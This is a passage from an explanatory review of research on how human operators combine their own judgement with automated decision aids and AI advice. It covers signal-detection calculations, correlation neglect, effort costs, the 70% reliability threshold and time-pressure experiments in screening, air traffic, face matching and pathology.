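Even a quick look helps with the weak aid, and each second adds less than the one before. With the strong aid, a quick look adds almost nothing because the operator needs a lot of evidence to justify any override. It takes them about 30 seconds to add a single point. In Lijo's model of a worker checking drafts, the first minute of checking was always the most productive. That is plausible when an error is obvious once found, such as a wrong date, but less so when the operator has to weigh uncertain evidence against a recommendation that is usually right.

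The square-root rule fails when more looking doesn't bring independent evidence. A second look at a blurred X-ray may correct a lapse of attention, but the image is just as ambiguous each time, so *d′* levels off. *Accumulation of Inertial Sensory Information*, which concerns people's sense of being turned in the dark, predicts the same leveling off when a source of noise doesn't depend on duration. An operator whose *d′* can never exceed 1.5 can add only about half a percentage point to the 93% aid's accuracy, however long they look.

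People may also stop taking in evidence once they have made up their minds. The running-total model represents this with a bound that ends the process when the total reaches it. Even over a few seconds, measured accuracy can improve less than the square-root rule predicts. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, people comparing the brightness of two disks were right 72.9% of the time after one second and 79.6% after three seconds, compared with the roughly 85% the rule predicts for three seconds.

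Once an operator has learned all they can from an image, more time helps only if they use it to gather other evidence, for example by taking an X-ray from another angle or opening the bag.

### Evidence the aid already has

New evidence is most valuable when the aid doesn't have it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor saw, the chance stays at 6.5%.

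The paper's main model covers the cases in between. The task is to estimate a quantity, and the loss is squared error. Many independent, equally noisy cues bear on the answer. The operator and the AI each have some of these cues and average the ones they have. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the operator also has. The AI's capability can be measured by how many cues it has relative to the operator.

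The operator in the model knows how good each estimate is but treats the two as independent, as the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' study, and so counts the shared cues twice. The paper calls this correlation neglect. The next table uses the paper's formulas with an overlap of 60% and assumes that the operator's cues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. Lower numbers are better.

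| AI's capability (operator = 1) | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator with AI, neglecting overlap | Operator with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

An operator who neglects overlap does slightly worse with the weakest AI than alone, because double counting does more harm than the few new cues do good. When the AI is as capable as the operator, the two together do better than either alone. With the strongest AI, this operator does better than they would alone, but worse than the AI.

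At this overlap, the AI starts to help the operator at a capability of 0.4, and above about 1.2 it is better to use the AI alone. If the overlap is only 25%, any AI helps, and using it alone is best only above about 2.6. If the overlap is more than 75%, the pair never beats both parties, so it is best to use whichever of the two is more capable. The 75% threshold depends on the assumption about prior knowledge, but in general an AI of any strength helps if the overlap is below one half.

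By contrast, an operator who correctly allows for the overlap uses the AI's estimate only for what it adds to their own, so having it never makes them do worse. As long as they have at least one cue that the AI lacks, they also do better than the AI alone, however capable it becomes. In this model, then, automation becomes the best choice because operators misuse the AI's estimate. But the advantage of using it correctly can be very small. With the strongest AI in the table, perfect use of both sources reduces the loss from 0.400 to 0.397, which may not be worth an operator's time.

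If a more capable AI draws its extra cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the operator already has stays about the same. That share changes if the AI gets access to a new kind of evidence, or if operators turn their attention to things the AI can't observe. The paper suggests training AI systems to predict what people miss. Its conclusion that the AI alone eventually does best depends on the assumption that operators never learn to correct for double counting.

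### When looking takes effort

In the models so far, the aid has no effect on how much evidence the operator gathers. Real operators can choose how much to gather, and they may gather less once they have a recommendation. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) model a person who can judge more accurately by paying more attention, which takes mental effort.

When there are two possible answers and both errors are equally bad, the person in effect has a target accuracy:

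target = e^(1/k) / (e^(1/k) + 1)

Here *k* is the effort attention takes relative to the value of a right answer. At a *k* of 0.72, for example, the target is 80%. If the person can do better than this by guessing from what they know, they don't look. Otherwise they look just hard enough to reach the target.

As a result, when an ordinary aid is equally reliable on every case, joint accuracy always equals that of the better party, so there is never any complementarity. Suppose the two answers are equally likely and the person's target is 80% accuracy. With a 70% reliable aid, they still end up at 80%, because they use the aid to save effort. With a 90% reliable aid, they accept every answer unchecked and end up at 90%. Looking less carefully is sensible given the effort that attention takes, though an outside observer might blame the person for it.

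Boyacı and colleagues mainly study a different kind of machine, whose information is always accurate but sometimes incomplete. Suppose 25 of 100 patients have a disease, and the machine correctly rules it out for 50 of the healthy ones. Half of the remaining 50 patients are ill. The formulas in Boyacı and colleagues' proofs give these results for a doctor with an 80% target:

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with machine |
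|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 80 | 90 |
| Ill patients missed | 18.3 | 5 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed as ill | 1.7 | 5 |

The machine alone would get at most 75 right, since it can't tell the last 50 patients apart, so this is complementarity. It arises because the machine settles some cases completely and leaves the others to the doctor. Total errors halve, but wrong diagnoses of healthy patients triple. The doctor's total effort also rises by about 56%, although they examine only half as many patients, because those who remain are the hardest to judge. Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their model such a machine never lowers accuracy but can increase one kind of error and the effort required.

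*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that this guarantee holds only when there are two possible states. In that case, advice never makes such a person's decisions worse on average, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. With three states, even advice that is never wrong can make those decisions worse on average.

In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients with one of three conditions. Of every 100 patients, 10 are severe cases who would each gain three units of benefit from treatment, 30 are mild cases who would each gain one unit, and 60 would each lose three units. Without AI, the doctor runs some tests, and the resulting treatment decisions give patients a total net benefit of about 36 units. An AI then identifies the severe cases perfectly, and treating those 10 patients gives a benefit of 30 units. Tests could still pick out some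 of the mild cases among the other 90, but the possible benefit no longer justifies the effort, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The total benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, although the doctor is better off because of the effort saved.

Chen and colleagues chose the numbers to show that such harm is possible, so the example doesn't indicate how common it is. They also prove that wherever such harm can occur, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They recommend that organisations using AI advice record how much follow-up testing and checking people do, as well as their final decisions.

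## Experiments that vary the aid's reliability

By the calculation above, an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who makes the best use of a 93% reliable aid is right 94.7% of the time, less than two percentage points better than the aid alone. When Bartlett and McCarley gave an aid of that reliability to people whose own sensitivity was about 2, the people did worse than the aid alone.

### Sorting orange from blue

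The participants were young adults recruited at Flinders University in Australia. They played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral into an orange strain and a blue one. Each sample was a square picture of orange and blue pixels. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being orange in an orange sample and a 48% chance in a blue one. The picture stayed on the screen until the person answered.

The aid's answer appeared for one second before each picture. Participants read that the aid tested the sample's chemistry, was right 93% of the time, and could be disagreed with freely. In fact, a computer drew the aid's evidence at random from one of two bell curves, one for each strain, with peaks three standard deviations apart (a d′ of 3). The draw did not depend on the pixels, so the aid's errors were independent of the person's.

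After some practice, each person sorted 100 pictures with the aid and 100 without it, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Bartlett and McCarley ran three versions of the experiment and analysed data from 36 people in each. The accuracy columns below assume that the two strains were equally common. A hit means calling an orange sample orange.

| | Hits / false alarms alone | Hits / false alarms with aid | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid |
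|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid also shows the strength of its evidence | 82% / 14% | 90% / 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Aid gives only its answer | 83% / 13% | 89% / 8% | 85% | 90.5% |
| Strength shown, points for accuracy | 82% / 14% | 90% / 10% | 84% | 90% |

The aid raised people's accuracy by about six percentage points, but they would have gained about nine by accepting everything it recommended. Harmful overrides therefore outnumbered correct ones by about three in every 100 cases. This happened even though people knew the aid's reliability, had as much time as they wanted, and had evidence that the aid lacked. Neither the points awarded nor the display of the aid's evidence made a clear difference.

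### Strategies that would give the same score

Bartlett and McCarley also calculated the d′ each person would have reached by using various strategies to combine their own judgement with the aid's. The table shows how far people fell short of each strategy, averaged over the three experiments.

| Strategy | Shortfall in d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both sides' graded evidence by sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Weight both sides' graded evidence equally | 0.92 |
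| Use the best cutoff after each recommendation | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| Go with the aid 93% of the time, otherwise with oneself | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 (people did better) |

The closest match is following the aid 93% of the time, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The shortfall of 0.11 could just about be due to chance.

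But people can reach the same d′ with very different sets of overrides, so this match doesn't show that they used the strategy. Bartlett and McCarley therefore also measured how strongly people leaned towards the aid's recommendation. Probability matching would have produced a lean about three times as large as they found.

An operator with a d′ of 2 who used probability matching would override the aid only once or twice in 100 cases, while the same operator with cutoffs like those Bartlett and McCarley estimated would override it about 10 times. People could override this often and still score nearly as well as probability matching only because they were much better than chance at choosing which cases to override.

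Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. One is that each person deferred to the aid on a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they felt of their own answer. To fit the data, these shares had to be spread evenly from never to always. The other is the contingent cutoff model described earlier, in which people overrode the aid when their own evidence was strong, but with cutoffs that moved in the right direction and not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the cutoff model because it seemed unlikely that people would have no common tendency in how often they deferred. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility rather than on a better fit to the data.

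If the cutoff account is right, people moved their cutoffs about half as far as they should have. The average cutoff was −0.54 after the aid said "orange" and 0.60 after it said "blue", whereas the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. For an operator with a d′ of 2, the earlier formulas give these results:

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
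| Cutoffs people used | 67% | 6% | 92.3% |
| Best cutoffs for this operator | 38% | 1% | 94.7% |

The operator with the smaller shifts catches two-thirds of the aid's mistakes, far more than the other operator, but still ends up less accurate. Their rejection ratio is about 11, and a 93% reliable aid requires more than 13. Someone watching them catch so many mistakes could easily conclude that the overrides were working well.

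The calculated 92.3% is higher than the 90% people achieved. One likely reason is that people differed a lot in how far they moved their cutoffs, and those who hardly moved them would lose much more than the average shift suggests.

### Weaker and stronger aids

Researchers have to vary an aid's quality to find out whether people adjust to it. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that the task was the same orange-and-blue sorting. The 85% and 96% aids made people better at telling the strains apart, but the 60% aid did not. Yet people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell furthest short of it with the 96% aid.

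People could look efficient with the weak aid without using it skillfully. The closer an aid is to guessing, the less weight the best strategy gives it, so someone who gives every aid too little weight will be close to the best strategy when the aid is weak.

The next table shows how large this effect could be for an operator with a d′ of 2. The figures are calculated from the same model, not measured in the experiment.

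| Aid alone | Operator ignores the aid | Operator moves cutoffs half as far as they should | Operator uses the best cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| 93% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

An operator loses half a point by ignoring the 60% reliable aid and 12.5 points by ignoring the 96% reliable one. An operator who moves the cutoffs only half as far as they should go loses a tenth of a point with the weakest aid and almost two points with the strongest.

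The third column also shows that this operator's overrides add about four percentage points to the 85% aid's accuracy, make almost no difference with the 93% aid, and take more than a point off the 96% aid's accuracy. The operator still gets the most cases right with the best aid, but would get even more right by accepting all its answers, which isn't true of the 60% or 85% aid.

*Leaving money on the table* varied the difficulty of the task as well as the aid's reliability between participants. All 127 did a detection task with and without an aid. They always used the aid less well than they could have, and their use of it was worst with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. The paper concludes that people don't rely more heavily on an aid when it gets better or when their own task gets harder, and that this makes them substantially less accurate than they could be.

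On harder tasks, operators have weaker evidence of their own and should require more of it before they contradict the aid. With a 93% reliable aid, the best cutoffs are about 0.9 from the midpoint for an operator with a d′ of 3, 1.3 for one with a d′ of 2, and 2.6 for one with a d′ of 1. If all three move their cutoffs by only 0.6, the operator with a d′ of 3 is right 97.0% of the time, against a best possible 97.3%. The one with a d′ of 2 is right 92.5% of the time, two points below their best. The one with a d′ of 1 is right only 83.6% of the time, more than nine points below the 93% they would get by accepting every recommendation.

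Operators who gain least by overriding therefore lose most if they fail to adjust. A fixed habit of moderate scepticism does a skilled operator little harm on easy cases but a lot on hard ones.

### The 70% threshold

Many papers on decision aids cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, below which an aid is supposed to do more harm than good. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at it.

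Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people worked both with and without an imperfect aid. The people could see all the information the aid used, and they knew the aid could be wrong. The studies provided 35 comparisons of aided with unaided performance. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. A few comparisons got 2 or −2, where a study had tested several levels of reliability and found significant differences between them. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability, which crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

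The threshold compares people who have an aid with people who don't, so it estimates how reliable an aid must be to help them. It doesn't measure whether overriding improves on the aid. Overriding tends to do that more easily when the aid is worse, as the break-even condition showed.

Information theory gives no reason for a threshold at 70% either. An operator who makes perfect use of an aid never does worse for having it, since they can always ignore it. If an aid with 65% reliability lowers performance, the cause must be something else, such as the time spent considering its answers or operators trusting it too much.

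Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a better measure, the size of each difference in standard deviations rather than only whether it was statistically significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a reliability threshold of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Differences in reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the aids' effects.

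Even this estimate depends heavily on two studies by one research group. Only these two found that an aid made performance worse, so without them there would have been no threshold to estimate. In both, people flew a simulated aircraft or drone, and the aid helped with a secondary task. With aids of 60% to 64% reliability, performance fell by as much as 2.4 standard deviations. In another study, where people only had to search a display, a 67% reliable aid improved performance by about three standard deviations. Reliability alone can't explain such a difference. A plausible explanation is that people with other work to do have less time to check an aid, and so notice fewer of its errors.

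### A test with a worthless aid

An aid that is right half the time on a two-answer task provides no information. If the straight line Rein and colleagues fitted still held at 50% reliability, such an aid would lower performance by about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave students at a university in Taiwan two seconds to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to judge and others hard. In some trials, a cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%. The other trials had no suggestion.

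The worthless 50% aid did not significantly reduce accuracy in either of the two experiments. In the second, which had 36 participants, people were slightly less accurate with it than without it, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this could easily be chance. The aid's main harm was that people took longer to answer with it in both experiments.

The 82% reliable aid made no significant difference on easy shapes. On hard shapes, it clearly improved accuracy in the second experiment, but in the first the gain was only about one point and uncertain. The 70% threshold doesn't account for how well operators do unaided, so even an aid well above it may not help if the task is easy enough for people to do alone.

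When people worked with one aid at a time, they did give the better aid more weight. In the first experiment, wrong suggestions from the 82% aid reduced accuracy more than wrong suggestions from the 50% aid. This difference may understate how much some people relied on the 82% aid, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four people who got fewer than half the hard shapes right when that aid was wrong. They took the low scores as a sign of poor engagement, but following the aid too closely would also produce such scores.

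In the second experiment, the aids alternated at random from trial to trial. People no longer seemed to treat one aid's suggestions differently from another's, although each aid had its own cartoon figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to keep track of how good each aid was, and judged each suggestion separately instead.

### How far people do adjust

People do adjust to an aid's reliability, even if they adjust too little. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. The higher the predictive value of an alarm, the more often people acted on it without checking. They responded similarly to the predictive value of an all-clear, and they checked the aid's answers more often when it performed worse.

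This is consistent with the dot experiments, because an operator can follow a better aid more often and still not follow it often enough. The best rate of checking in Schuler's studies also depended on how much checking took away from the other task, so a steady rise in following the aid is not evidence that operators used it well.

Averages can also hide what individual operators do. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 university students kept a drifting circle centred on a target while an aid warned them of people hidden in photographs. They could look at only one display at a time, so checking the photographs meant neglecting the circle. The aid was right in 80 of 100 trials. Its alarms were correct 70% of the time and its all-clears 84%, but nobody told the students this.

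Students acted on 29% of the alarms without checking the photographs in the first quarter of the trials, and on 54% in the last quarter. For all-clears, the rate rose from 44% to 65%. The group as a whole seemed to be moving towards probability matching, as the rates at which it followed the aid approached the aid's predictive values.

Hardly any students followed the aid about 54% of the time. In the last quarter, 16 students acted on more than 90% of the alarms without checking, and 15 did so on fewer than 10%. As in the dot task, the average was fairly close to what a strategy most people weren't using would produce.

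Following the aid gave the students more time for the circle, where their scores rose by almost a third, while their scores on the photographs stayed about the same. Schuler and Yang also argue that always following the aid makes sense because its reliability was above the 70% threshold. This doesn't follow, because an 80% reliable aid may be worth having even if some of its recommendations are worth overriding. Whether they are depends on how much better the student would do by checking and how many points they would lose on the circle meanwhile.

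### Beyond dots, students and stated reliability

The dot experiments are good for isolating how people weigh their own evidence against an aid's, but we can learn little from them about operators who can gather more. A screener who doubts an all-clear can open the bag, whereas participants could not find out what a speckled square was really made of, however long they looked. The decisions about the two strains were also equally serious, so the experiments did not test how people would adjust if one kind of error were far worse than the other.

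Telling people how reliable an aid is and giving them feedback after every decision should help them rely on it the right amount, but few operators get either at work. Telling people an aid's reliability may have little effect, though. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which an aid was always 75% reliable, but some people were told it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. Schuler reports that in the same experiment, the figure people heard did not affect how often they followed the aid.

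The students in these studies also had much less practice than professionals, and little reason to care about the result. Adding points for accuracy did not help in the dot task, but Bartlett and McCarley note that stronger incentives or different feedback might. Experience can make operators better at the task, and by the calculations above, a fixed amount of scepticism then does less harm. But experience does not necessarily teach them how much to trust an aid.

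One study in Rein and colleagues' analysis tested certified air traffic controllers. A 67% reliable aid made almost no difference to their performance, and a 75% reliable one improved it by about half a standard deviation. The more reliable aid helped them, but the study doesn't show whether they outperformed the aid alone. Bartlett and McCarley have since compared experts with non-experts directly, in a 2024 paper listed on the University of Adelaide's *Dr Megan Bartlett* page. Its title, *Experts and Non-Experts Use Diagnostic Aids Inefficiently*, gives the result.

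## Experiments that vary the time to decide

People in the dot experiments could study each picture for as long as they liked. Many operators can't, because a queue is waiting or the situation will change before they finish looking. A time limit weakens an operator's own evidence, which lowers joint accuracy. It may also make them more willing to accept the aid's answer, which raises joint accuracy if the aid is good enough.

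In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People with less time followed the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

The result for the unreliable aid comes from comparing hurried people with unhurried people. It shows that the extra time helped, but not that anyone's overrides improved on the aid, because both groups could have done worse than the aid alone.

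Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less with easy targets than with hard ones.

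### How a time limit can raise accuracy

The earlier formulas produce the same pattern. The next table applies them to four imaginary operators. Targets are present half the time, and the aid is equally accurate whether or not a target is present. Operators who weigh the aid's answer against their own evidence move their cutoffs half as far as they should, roughly as people did in the dot task.

| Operator | Joint accuracy with a 65% aid | Joint accuracy with a 95% aid |
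|---|---|---|
| Hurried, accepts everything | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| Hurried, weighs the aid's answer (d′ of 1) | 71.6% | 93.5% |
| Has time, hard target (d′ of 2) | 85.0% | 94.1% |
| Has time, easy target (d′ of 4) | 97.8% | 98.9% |

With the 95% aid and a hard target, an operator who accepts everything is almost one point more accurate than one who looks carefully, but only because the careful operator overrides too readily. With the best cutoffs, the careful operator would be right 96.0% of the time. With the 65% aid, accepting everything lowers accuracy by 20 points. If the target is easy, taking time improves accuracy even with the 95% aid, because an operator who can see the target clearly has good reason to contradict a wrong answer.

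Rice and colleagues suggest that their results point to a way to stop people underusing highly reliable aids. Time pressure might do that, but if accepting all of the aid's advice is the best policy, an organisation could get the same accuracy by letting the aid decide. The time limit would also keep operators from catching errors if the aid later became less reliable.

### Five or ten seconds per bag

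Hurrying people does not always make them follow an aid more. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no sign of this effect among 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had five seconds per image and others had ten. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the experimenters record how much of it they searched.

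Each person judged half the images alone and half with an aid that gave its answer before the image appeared. Half the bags contained a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time, and eight in nine of its errors were false alarms. The next table combines the two time limits, using figures derived from the published averages.

| | Weapons found | Harmless bags cleared | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
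| Aid alone | 97% | 73% | 85.0% |
| People alone | 90% | 87% | 88.3% |
| People with the aid | 90% | 83% | 86.3% |

People found no more weapons with the aid than without it, and they flagged more harmless bags, so they would have been more accurate without it. Their overrides made overall accuracy slightly higher than the aid's own, but they also missed some weapons that the aid had detected.

The time limit affected accuracy more than the aid did. Across images with and without the aid, people given ten seconds were right 90.4% of the time, and people given five seconds were right 83.7% of the time. The aid's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. If it lowered accuracy by about two points in both, people using it were right roughly 89% of the time with ten seconds and 83% with five. The aid alone was right 85% of the time, so people probably improved on it by overriding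 only when they had the extra five seconds.

Searchers can stop once they find a weapon, but must keep looking to be sure a bag is harmless. Mouse movements showed that hurried people moved faster but still searched less of the harmless bags, so they were declaring bags safe on less evidence. The shorter limit reduced accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and 4.0 on bags without one. People also searched less of the harmless bags when they had the aid, much as Boyacı and colleagues' model, in which attention takes effort, would predict.

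Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why their result differs from those of the drone experiments. The earlier time limits were much tighter, which may have all but forced people to follow the aid. Their aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was easy enough that people did better alone. People given ten seconds took less than five, on average, to reach a correct answer.

A better aid did not reverse the result, however. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two luggage-screening experiments with time limits of 4.5 and nine seconds. Some people had a highly reliable aid, some had a less reliable one, and others worked alone. The shorter limit did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. They may have behaved like the hurried operator in the first table who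 still weighs the aid's answer. That operator has lost some evidence but doesn't rely on the aid enough to make up for it.

### Why a correct override takes longer

Contradicting an aid takes longer than reaching the same answer alone. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues measured the difference in a simulated air traffic task (*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*). Each of 24 people judged 2,400 times whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half the time alone and half with a 90% reliable aid. They had up to eight seconds for each judgement.

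| | Accuracy | Average time to a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Comparable trials without the aid | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| Matched trials without the aid | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

People took almost half a second (23%) longer to correctly override the aid than to answer correctly about matched pairs of aircraft without it. Even when the aid was right, it saved them no time.

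Strickland and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, each at its own rate, and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches its threshold first. Advice could speed up the build-up for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow it down for the other answer (inhibition). When they fitted the model to the data, they found some excitation but far more inhibition.

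A simplified race without random variation shows how inhibition delays an override. Suppose the right answer needs 100 points of evidence to reach the threshold. Without advice, it gains 50 points a second and takes two seconds. If wrong advice slows it to 40 points a second, it takes two and a half. In the full model, the rates vary from trial to trial, so slowing the right answer also makes the wrong one more likely to finish first, and people make more mistakes.

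Inhibition has an advantage over excitation because slowing one answer can never bring the other to its threshold, so the person still has to look at the aircraft before responding. But if overrides work this way, a tight deadline is likely to cut off more correct overrides than matched unaided answers. The experiment did not test this directly, since people ran out of time on fewer than 0.2% of trials. Practice also reduced the average delay that the aid added to people's right answers, from about 0.4 seconds in the first session to about 0.1 seconds in the second.

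Despite the delay, these people beat both benchmarks:

joint accuracy = (0.9 × 0.94) + (0.1 × 0.73) ≈ 0.92

The aid alone was 90% accurate, and people alone were 89% accurate. People using the aid rejected 73% of its wrong recommendations and 6% of its right ones. The ratio of those rates is about 12, and overriding a 90% reliable aid improves on its accuracy when the ratio is above 9. The aid's errors fell on random trials, so they weren't concentrated on the aircraft pairs that people also found hard.

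By the earlier formulas, people this accurate could have been right almost 95% of the time with the best cutoffs. But the experiment penalized accepting a wrong recommendation nine times as heavily as rejecting a right one, so overriding was worthwhile whenever the aid's chance of being right fell below about 83%, rather than the 50% that would apply if only accuracy counted. Participants did not know the exact penalties, but they knew that accepting a wrong answer was penalized much more heavily. Their readiness to override may therefore have been sensible given how they were paid, even though it looks excessive when one counts only right answers.

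### Advice before or after a first answer

In Rieger and Manzey's first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and the shorter time limit lowered performance whether or not people had an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance only for people who had no aid.

Two later studies also tested advice that arrives after a first answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After answering, people saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They could then take as long as they liked to give a final answer, but could no longer see the photographs.

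Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which players chose a medicine for a sick alien, based on a list of rules and symptoms. The best medicine earned full marks and a second-best one earned half. An AI that averaged 70% gave a recommendation with a short reason, either at the start or after the person's first answer. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw timers with a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle, and others saw no timers.

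The next table shows results from both studies. The figures for unaided face matching follow from the published averages.

| Task and time | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ten seconds, advice after | 67.6% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Faces, two seconds, advice after | 62.8% | 92.3% | 77.6% |
| Puzzles, no timers, advice after | 66% | 70% | 79% |
| Puzzles with timers, advice after | 51% | 70% | 76% |
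| Puzzles, no timers, advice first | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| Puzzles with timers, advice first | 51% | 70% | 74% |

Time pressure reduced people's accuracy less when they had an aid. The aid's reliability doesn't depend on how long the operator has to look, so following it recovers some of the accuracy lost to the time limit.

On the puzzles, advice helped hurried people about equally whether it came before or after they gave a first answer. The order had more effect on their speed and how often they accepted the AI's recommendations. When advice came first, hurried people took 41 seconds per puzzle and accepted 59% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations. When it came after a first answer, they took 55 seconds and accepted 44%. So Rieger and Manzey's finding that an aid protects against time pressure only if its advice comes last does not hold for every task.

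People can follow an aid more under time pressure without trusting it more. In the face-matching task, people changed 17.7% of their answers after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people's first answers were wrong more often, so an accurate aid disagreed with them more often and they had more chances to switch.

When the face recognition system was wrong, its verdict lowered people's accuracy at every time limit. Accuracy fell by 44% in relative terms after two seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten, but each person saw only two such errors per time limit, so the difference could be due to chance.

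The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had to look at a problem and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of more time to look depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. An operator who gets advice at the last moment may therefore stick with their first answer, even if the advice is good.

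Most of the people in these experiments had no professional experience of the task. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them for more than 15 years. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

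Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, respectively. They gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight under the countdown (0.48 compared with 0.41), but still slightly less than they gave their own earlier estimate.

A smaller average error does not guarantee better decisions. One way of sequencing tumour DNA needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it can matter most which side of 25% an estimate falls on. In 38 of 560 cases, the experts moved from the right side to the wrong side, in line with a mistaken AI. They moved from the wrong side to the right side, in line with a correct AI, in 29 cases.

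There were 19 moves from right to wrong in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. These are few cases, and the AI may not have caused every move. Someone who repeats an estimate near 25% after two weeks could easily land on the other side of the line without any advice.

### People who check and people who don't

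The average puzzle scores don't show how much people differed. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they accepted the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations. The half who accepted fewer scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without AI, with or without timers, but the other half did not beat both.

Dividing people this way partly guarantees the result, because anyone who accepts fewer bad recommendations has more chances to score well. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also classified people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the second ten. The pattern was the same, except that among people who had no timers and saw the advice first, those who relied less on the AI no longer had a clearly significant advantage over people without it.

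This suggests that some people have a fairly stable habit of checking, which they keep even when they have less time. Personality questionnaires predicted people's over-reliance only weakly, if at all, and their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted it better.

Some participants got a random mixture of no advice, advice before answering, and advice after a first answer. Under time pressure, those who over-relied on the AI averaged 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after. Answering first brought them up to about the AI's own average, but not beyond it. People who relied less on the AI did about equally well on hard puzzles either way, and were faster when the advice came first. Making everyone answer first would therefore slow down the people who were already checking the advice. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so the exact figures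 may not replicate.

### When other work is waiting

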